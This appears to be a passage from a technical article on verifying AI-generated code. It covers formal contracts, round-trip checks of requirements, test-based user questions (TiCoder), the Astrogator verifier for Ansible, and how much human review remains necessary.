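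Existing models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. A task counts as solved if the code verifies, even if the code is a trivial solution to an incomplete contract. Giving the models the plain-language description as well did not significantly improve their scores.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a more thorough audit of a smaller collection, the Lean benchmark CLEVER. AI agents flagged 80 of its 161 reference entries, whereas Feng and colleagues had found 18 faulty problems. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. If a reference contract is faulty, a model's contract that is provably equivalent to it has the same fault, but the benchmark would count it as correct.

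Contracts for larger programs are harder still. *SWE-Proof* (2026) applies formal proofs to real issues in software repositories and uses an adversarial audit, in which an attacker tries to show that a contract is inadequate. The audit rejected between a third and a half of the contracts when models wrote only the contract, and close to two thirds when they carried out the whole task. These results suggest that models often write inadequate contracts for realistic tasks, so it is risky to assume that another model will notice the problem. We can't infer from them how many faulty contracts Clover would accept, because the audit replaced Clover's comparisons with a different test.

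### Requirements that survive a round trip

The examples so far mostly check other artifacts against a requirement that is assumed to be right. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, instead examined 64 published safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the requirements into formulas, back into plain language, and into formulas again. An SMT solver found all 64 final formulas equivalent to the first ones.

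Other tests still found problems in 13 of the 64 requirements. The model formalized each requirement five times, and for 12 of them the formulas differed in meaning. Two requirements were redundant because the others already implied them, and one of these was also among the 12.

One ambiguity concerns how much air the machine may detect in the blood before it reacts. The limit is 0.2 mL for a flow of "0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min", so the requirements do not make clear which limit applies at exactly 200 mL/min. A round trip can easily miss this, because the first formula has to include or exclude 200 and the later steps repeat that choice.

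Hall and Eiers had the model rewrite the 12 ambiguous requirements until all five formalizations agreed. All 12 reached agreement, but this did not guarantee that the new wording was right. One requirement originally had the machine supply an anti-clotting drug "at the set rate or set volume", but the clarified version specifies only the set rate. Its formalizations all agree, although it may no longer describe the machine that the manufacturer wants. Hall and Eiers therefore have the user review the final wording, and they acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the formulas were faithful.

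One of the redundant requirements may be more serious. It requires the software to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the return line falls below a lower limit. Another requirement states that the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. Together, they make the alarm condition impossible. If a programmer used the second requirement as a precondition, code with no alarm could pass verification, but the proof would not cover a machine whose pressure did fall below the limit.

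In another experiment, Hall and Eiers changed each of the 64 requirements in turn to introduce a plausible safety fault. For example, one original requirement tells the machine to disconnect the patient's blood filter from the cleaning fluid and sound an alarm if the fluid is below 33 °C, and the altered version requires the opposite. None of the changes contradicted the remaining requirements, so a consistency check alone would have missed them all. Hall and Eiers detected 63 of them by comparing each altered requirement with the original. If a user writes the wrong requirement from the start, there is no correct original to compare it with.

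## What people still have to review

A person who reviews a program checks that the code meets its contract, that the contract matches the docstring, and that the docstring describes the right behavior. Cross-checking replaces part of this work, but someone must also decide what to do with the programs it rejects.

| Job | What the checks contribute | What remains for people |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the code with the contract | A successful proof replaces this job | Make sure the proof rests on no unproved assumptions |
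| Compare the contract with the docstring | Reconstructions find many mismatches | Look for the mismatches that the model missed |
| Decide whether the docstring asks for the right thing | Nothing | The whole job |
| Resolve rejections | The checks create this job | Find out which artifact is wrong, if any |

If Dafny proves that the code for the array maximum meets its contract, nobody has to trace the loop to see whether it skips an element. But the reviewer still has to trust Dafny, including its solver and compiler, and any assumptions in the program that Dafny accepts without proof. For example, Dafny accepts the condition in an `assume` statement without proving it, and after `assume false` it accepts everything that follows. A text search finds these statements quickly, but someone has to judge the results. Dafny also cannot check that calls from programs in other languages meet the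 function's precondition.

People still have to compare the contract with the docstring, because the checks only partly replace that work. Even claimcheck's blind translation missed about one in 18 of the mismatched Dafny pairs. Reviewers can concentrate on faults the checks often miss, such as postconditions that omit a requirement and preconditions that exclude valid inputs.

Clover does not check whether the docstring asks for the right thing. As Lahiri argues, only the user can confirm that. Sun and colleagues assume that a precise description of the desired function exists before Clover starts. To judge "second largest" in the earlier example, a reviewer has to know that the sports club wants the score of the person in second place.

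### How many accepted programs are right

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and 400 are right, the same share that GPT-4 achieved on its first try with CloverBench's docstrings. If 87% of the right programs pass, as in Clover's experiment with ten repetitions, the checks accept 348 and reject 52. The share of wrong programs that pass is much less certain. The lowest rate in this table is the simple upper bound from Clover's 240 altered programs:

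| Share of wrong programs that pass | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share of accepted programs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 348 | about 8 | 98% |
| 5% | 348 | 30 | 92% |
| 20% | 348 | 120 | 74% |

The 20% rate is plausible. Even checks that caught every other mistake would miss 20% of wrong programs if one in five had the same mistake in its docstring, contract and code.

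### Which programs to read

A team could read all 1,000 programs, only the rejected ones, or the rejected ones and a random sample of the accepted ones. The next table assumes a sample of 50 and a reader who never makes a mistake:

| Policy | 1.25% of wrong programs pass | 5% pass | 20% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 1,000 read, 0 wrong left | 1,000 read, 0 wrong left | 1,000 read, 0 wrong left |
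| Read only rejections | 644 read, 8 wrong left | 622 read, 30 wrong left | 532 read, 120 wrong left |
| Read rejections and 50 acceptances | 694 read, 7 wrong left | 672 read, 26 wrong left | 582 read, 107 wrong left |

Reviewers who read only the rejected programs save more than a third of the work, but they never find a shared mistake, because a program with such a mistake passes the checks. This policy also saves the most work when the checks perform worst. The number of programs to read falls from 644 to 532 only because more wrong programs pass.

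The sample lets the team estimate how many mistakes there are, though it removes few of them. At the 5% rate, it would contain about four wrong programs on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 1%. At the 1.25% rate, that chance is about 30%. If all 50 programs turn out to be right, the team can be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of the accepted programs are wrong. These estimates hold only if the reader compares each program with what the user wants, because the code has already passed a comparison with its docstring.

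Real readers make mistakes, which changes the result. If a reader approves every right program but also one in five of the wrong ones, reading everything leaves 120 wrong programs in use. At the 5% rate, reading only the rejections leaves 144, because the checks accept 30 and the reader approves another 114 that the checks had correctly rejected. Discarding every rejected program unread would leave only 30 wrong programs, but would also lose 52 right ones.

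Discarding rejected programs is often practical for new code, since a model can write another version. It also saves a lot of reading, because at the 5% rate only 52 of the 622 rejected programs are correct, and a reader would have to go through about 12 to find a correct one.

### Resolving a rejection

When a check finds a conflict in a program that a company already uses, the company can't just discard the program, so someone has to find the cause. Clover rejected nine existing programs in MBPP-DFY-50. Three were right and six were wrong, usually because the docstring and contract disagreed about which inputs the function permits. To decide whether to change the docstring or the contract, a reviewer would need to know how other programs use the function.

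A concrete input can make the decision easier. When two formulas differ, an SMT solver can return values that show the difference, as Amrollahi and colleagues point out. Suppose the original contract for `SecondLargest` requires 3 for [5, 5, 3], while GPT-4's new contract requires 5. The club can then choose the result it wants without reading either contract.

Once one contract matches in Clover's doc2anno check, nobody looks at the attempts that produced a different one. Those attempts may be the best available sign that the docstring is ambiguous, so it would make sense for Clover to show them to the user before it accepts the program.

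### What to show the user

The club could review its function in several forms:

| What the club sees | What it may notice | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The docstring: "Returns the second largest element of the array a" | A request for the wrong function | The second meaning, because the club reads its own into the words |
| The contract, in logic | The exact treatment of ties, if someone can read Dafny | A missing condition |
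| A blind back-translation: "Returns the largest value below the maximum" | That the function ignores repeated top scores | Any detail that the translation leaves out |
| A question: "Should [5, 5, 3] give 3 or 5?" | That the function gives the wrong answer | Mistakes that affect only other inputs |

The docstring is the easiest to read but the least likely to reveal this problem. The contract is exact, but even experts overlook gaps in it, as they did in GPT-4's contract for the common elements of two arrays. More people can read a back-translation of the contract, though it can lose precision. People can answer the question about [5, 5, 3] without knowing logic or programming, but someone has to find that input first.

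### Asking about test results

A tool can search for such inputs automatically. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, present TiCoder, which has a language model write many candidate programs and tests from one request. TiCoder runs each test on every candidate and looks for the test that divides them most evenly. If `p` candidates pass a test and `f` fail it, the test's score is:

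```
score = min(p, f) / max(p, f)
```

TiCoder gives a test a higher score the more evenly it splits the candidates. With ten candidates, a test that five pass and five fail scores 1, while a test that nine pass and one fails scores 0.11. TiCoder asks the user whether the highest-scoring test is correct, removes the candidates that conflict with the answer, and can then ask about another test. An even split removes half of the candidates whichever answer the user gives.

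A test with the input [5, 5, 3] can reveal the ambiguity if some candidates return 3 and others return 5. But if they all return 3, the test scores 0 and TiCoder does not favor it. This search therefore has the same weakness as Clover's reconstructions when the model's outputs all follow the same interpretation of the request.

Lahiri reports that TiCoder raised the share of correct evaluations of AI-written code from 40% to 84% in a study of 15 professional developers, but the original paper lists six participants from industry and nine from academia. Each participant worked on three short Python tasks, with a different assistant for each and up to 15 minutes per task. The researchers varied which assistant each person used for which task.

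Every task came with five programs, one correct and four with mistakes that GPT-3.5 had made. Participants had to pick the correct program or say that none of those they saw was correct. One of the three assistants showed all five programs. The second first showed two tests and asked whether each should pass, and the third first showed two inputs and asked for the correct outputs. The second and third assistants then removed the programs that conflicted with the answers, which left three or four if the answers were right.

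| | No questions | Judge two tests | Supply two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correctness (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Mean time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental workload (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

For correctness, only the difference between 0.40 and 0.84 was statistically significant. Workload was significantly lower with both kinds of question. The differences in time could be due to chance.

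The questions helped participants by giving them concrete examples to think about and by removing some wrong programs, which also made guessing easier. These two effects can't be separated in the study. The researchers also told participants what each function should do and answered their questions about it, so the study is better evidence that tests help people judge code than that tests help people notice an ambiguity in their own request.

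One of the participants' tasks asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the result 0 correctly approved it, but half of those who had to supply the result wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have approved a test that gave 3. Approving a wrong test makes TiCoder remove every correct program. The researchers recommend letting users skip a question when they are unsure.

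Fakhoury and colleagues also simulated a user who always answers correctly. On 427 Python problems, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 70% without TiCoder to 81% after one yes-or-no question and 83% after five. The model is old, but the small gain from the later questions suggests that a user may not need to answer many. Some of the initial gain may come not from the user's answer but from TiCoder, which also ranks the candidates by how many generated tests they pass.

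### Testing the contract on the user's examples

A user's examples can also test a contract directly. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* describes a tool that, like Spec-Harness, uses Dafny to check whether a contract accepts correct outputs and rejects altered ones. Spec-Harness gets the correct outputs by running code, but if the user supplies them, the test can run before any code exists, and a bug in the code cannot affect the result.

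One example would be enough for the sports club. If the club says that [5, 5, 3] should give 5, that example fails the contract for `SecondLargest`, which requires an element larger than the result.

The tool found a misreading of this kind. A task asked for a function that removes every number that occurs more than once, but GPT-4 wrote a contract that keeps one copy of each. The contract failed on the task's examples.

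Altered outputs reveal contracts that are too weak. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the common elements are [4, 5]. GPT-4's contract rejected the altered output [6] but accepted [4] and [5], which are each missing an element. It scored 0.6, where 1 means the contract rejected every altered output. The tool also found gaps in at least two other contracts that reviewers had labelled strong. One of them, for the largest difference between any two elements of a list, accepted any number at least that large.

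At the time of the paper, the tool could handle only 64 of the 153 contracts in the collection. Many of the failures came from its simple method of reading Dafny files, but some were harder to fix. A verifier can struggle to evaluate a general formula for one particular value. To show that 97 is prime, for example, the solver has to check every number up to 96 as a possible divisor.

The examples can also be wrong. In a test for a function that cubes a number, someone had written 25 instead of 125 as the cube of 5, so a correct contract failed the test. Anyone who relies on examples has to review them too, although a few inputs and outputs are easier to check than a contract.

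### A formal request that the user can read

Examples cover only the cases that someone thinks to include. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, propose that the user instead approve a formal statement of the whole request. Their system, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for setting up and managing remote computers. Its formal statements resemble English:

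```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

The word "remote" means that both locations are on the remote computer, not on the controller, which runs Ansible. The user does not need to know technical details, such as the name of a software package on each operating system, because a knowledge base that the researchers compiled by hand supplies them.

Councilman and colleagues define U as the set of programs the user would accept and S as the set of programs that satisfy the formal statement. A verifier can check whether a program is in S, but only the user can say whether it is in U. If the statement is right but leaves some details open, S contains all of U and also some programs the user would reject.

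Astrogator therefore divides the review between the verifier and the user. The verifier checks that the program satisfies the statement and lists the assumptions the program makes about details the statement leaves open, such as that a certain user account already exists. The user then decides whether those assumptions are reasonable.

Councilman and colleagues had six models write ten programs for each of 21 tasks, 1,260 in all. They used tests on virtual machines to determine which programs were right:

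| | Right programs | Wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Astrogator accepted | 277 | 70 |
| Astrogator rejected | 57 | 856 |

About 80% of the programs Astrogator accepted were correct. It accepted 83% of the correct programs and 7.6% of the incorrect ones, but only 27% of all the programs were correct. If 40% had been correct, as in the example with 1,000 programs, 88% of the accepted programs would have been correct at the same acceptance rates.

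One task accounted for 49 of the 70 wrong acceptances. It asked for a program to copy a file from one location on the remote computer to another, and none of the 60 programs did this correctly. The programs that Astrogator accepted copied the file from the controller instead. They would produce the right result if the controller had a file with the same contents, so Astrogator treated this as an assumption. When the researchers tried a similar request, all six models again wrote only programs that copied from the controller. Comparing the models' programs with one another, as TiCoder does, would not have revealed this misreading.

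A user could have caught it, because Astrogator's output includes the assumption about the file. Of the 70 wrong acceptances, 61 depended on assumptions that did not hold in the tests. If a user had rejected those 61 programs and no correct ones, 97% of the accepted programs would have been correct. But no users took part in the experiment. The researchers wrote the formal statements themselves and accepted every program that satisfied them under some assumptions. We therefore don't know how often people would approve a wrong statement or overlook an unreasonable assumption.

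People can misunderstand a statement even when it is easy to read. Astrogator, for example, permits additional actions unless the statement rules them out. One task was to write a program that creates a file if it does not already exist. Astrogator accepted four programs that always overwrote the file, although most people would take the task to mean that the program should leave an existing file alone.

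Astrogator rejected 57 correct programs, 39 of them because the knowledge base accepted only one of several valid answers. For example, it required the setting `LC_ALL=C` and rejected `LC_ALL="C"`, which works equally well. Someone who investigated these rejections would have to correct the checker instead of the program.

### Automatic acceptance or expert review

Sun and colleagues hope that tools like Clover will eventually accept programs without human review. They argue that experts cannot keep up with the amount of code models produce, and they cite research in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident about it. They predict that better models and verifiers will make it feasible to generate verified code fully automatically, although they allow that human steps may still be needed. The TiCoder study partly supports their concern about human review,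 since participants who received no tests from the assistant judged the programs correctly only 40% of the time.

Amrollahi and colleagues warn against using their system's formulas in safety-critical applications, such as medical devices and autonomous systems, unless a qualified expert in formal methods has independently reviewed them. This applies even to formulas that pass the round trip.

These positions are partly compatible. Sun and colleagues describe a long-term goal for programs with precise docstrings, while Amrollahi and colleagues give advice about the output of a current system when a mistake could injure someone. A team might reasonably accept photo-sorting programs automatically, even if 2% of them were wrong, and still insist on expert review of the software for a dialysis machine.

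The dialysis machine, however, would also need a reviewer who understands the machine and the risk to the patient. The expert in formal methods could confirm that a formula matches the written requirement, but could not decide which limit on air in the blood should apply at a flow of exactly 200 mL/min.
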